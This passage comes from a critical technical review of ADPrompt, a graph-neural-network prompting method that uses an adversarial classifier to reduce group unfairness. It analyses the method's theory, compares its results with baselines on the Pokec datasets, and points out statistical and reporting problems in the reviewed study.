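The double bar joins the two people's vectors end to end, and each layer has its own trainable matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$. If Ana's message to Cora contains a strong northern component, the correction could subtract it and leave the rest. A correction close to $-\tilde h_j$ would cancel the message, much like deleting the link.

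An adversary $\omega$ supplies the pressure to hide the group. It is a linear classifier that tries to predict each person's sensitive attribute from the final representation. The gate $\psi$, the message corrections $\varphi$ and the task classifier $\pi$ train together against it:

$$\min_{\psi,\varphi,\pi}\;\max_{\omega}\;\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}-\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

Training updates the adversary to lower its loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$, and updates the prompts to raise that loss while lowering the task loss. In the experiments, $\lambda$ values between 5 and 7 usually balanced accuracy and fairness best.

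A linear adversary, like a linear probe, fails once α is zero. So ADPrompt mainly rewards shrinking α, much as MinMax does, and non-linear group information can remain.

The theory behind the gate is weaker than Yang and colleagues suggest. They correctly note that the gated features can't contain more information about the group than the originals, but this is true of any function of the features, so it doesn't show that the gate removes any information. From this they wrongly infer that the difference between the groups' mean features can't grow. Suppose northerners all have a value of 2 and southerners are split evenly between 0 and 4, so both groups average 2. A gate that halves only the value 4 lowers the southern average to 1. The difference grows from 0 to 1, although the feature now reveals less about region. Their layer-by-layer bound, discussed earlier, starts from this difference.

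### How well the prompts worked

Yang and colleagues compared ADPrompt with seven alternatives on the same frozen encoders. They again used one graph for both pre-training and the task, apparently with the sensitive attribute among the inputs. On Credit and German, ADPrompt and the classifiers without prompts were less accurate than always predicting the most common label, so those results are uninformative and the table covers only the two Pokec graphs. Each cell shows accuracy, the parity gap and the equal opportunity gap, averaged from the published results for the four pre-training methods.

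| Method | Pokec-n | Pokec-z |
|---|---|---|
| New classifier only | 70.3 / 3.0 / 2.7 | 70.4 / 6.1 / 3.8 |
| Adversarial learning | 70.4 / 2.2 / 1.7 | 70.6 / 5.8 / 2.8 |
| GPF (no fairness objective) | 69.4 / 1.9 / 2.9 | 69.7 / 1.8 / 2.8 |
| GPF-plus (no fairness objective) | 70.7 / 1.9 / 1.7 | 70.5 / 1.9 / 2.9 |
| FPrompt | 71.1 / 1.6 / 2.9 | 68.2 / 1.6 / 1.8 |
| ADPrompt | 73.8 / 1.1 / 1.1 | 70.5 / 0.8 / 1.0 |

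ADPrompt had the smallest average gaps on both graphs without losing accuracy. But GPF, which adds the same trainable vector to everyone's features and has no fairness objective, reduced the average parity gap on Pokec-z from 6.1 to 1.8 points, about four fifths of the reduction ADPrompt achieved. Most of the improvement in parity may therefore be unrelated to hiding people's regions. The prompts may have changed the share of people who receive a positive prediction, but Yang and colleagues don't report it.

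The equal opportunity gap gives better evidence that ADPrompt's fairness objective works. GPF barely changed the gap on Pokec-n and reduced it by only a point on Pokec-z, while ADPrompt more than halved it on both datasets.

ADPrompt did not always outperform the other methods. With GraphCL on Pokec-n, its equal opportunity gap was 1.27 points, compared with 0.54 for FPrompt and 0.35 for adversarial learning. With DGI on German, the equal opportunity gap was 1.18 for ADPrompt and 0.82 for adversarial learning. With GAE on Pokec-z, FPrompt had a smaller parity gap than ADPrompt (0.69 versus 0.84), but its accuracy was almost 7 points lower. With BGRL on Pokec-z, compared with a new classifier alone, ADPrompt reduced the parity gap by less than half a point and lowered accuracy by 4 points.

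Many of these differences are too small to matter. A Pokec-z test set has about 13,600 people, so a classifier with no real gap between regions would still show a parity gap of about 0.7 points by chance. Averaging three runs doesn't cancel out these chance gaps, because each is recorded as an absolute value. ADPrompt's average of 0.8 is therefore close to the smallest gap the experiment could detect, and ranking methods whose gaps are below one point means little.

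It is hard to tell which parts of ADPrompt matter. Yang and colleagues found that the gate gave lower multipliers to explicit sensitive columns, such as gender and age, than to other features. A developer could get some of that benefit by deleting those columns before adaptation, but they didn't include this option in their comparison. In an ablation with DGI pre-training, removing either the gate or the message corrections made the results worse. In another ablation, they corrected messages at only one of the two layers. With GAE, they report the same accuracy, 54.68%, for the second-layer version on Credit, German and Pokec-n, which is almost certainly an error.

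The main comparison contains similar errors. FPrompt has the same accuracy (68.83%) and equal opportunity gap (3.03 points) with BGRL on Pokec-n as with DGI on Pokec-z. Self-pro, another prompting method, has an accuracy of 70.40% and a parity gap of 3.16 points in both of these settings. The adversarial-learning results match those in the 10-shot table in 45 of 48 cells, and the classifier-only results match almost entirely, so ADPrompt's competitors may have had a different number of labels than ADPrompt. The appendix also describes adversarial learning as training against perturbed links and features, which would make it a method for robustness rather than fairness.

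GraphPAR isn't among the seven alternatives, although it came out before ADPrompt and also uses frozen encoders. On Pokec-z with DGI, GraphPAR with MinMax reduced the parity gap from 4.69 to 1.64 points, and ADPrompt reduced it from 6.12 to 0.70. We can't rank the two methods from these figures because the studies used different numbers of labels. A fair comparison would give both methods the same encoder, labels and known sensitive attributes, and would include GPF to measure how much prompting alone narrows the gap.
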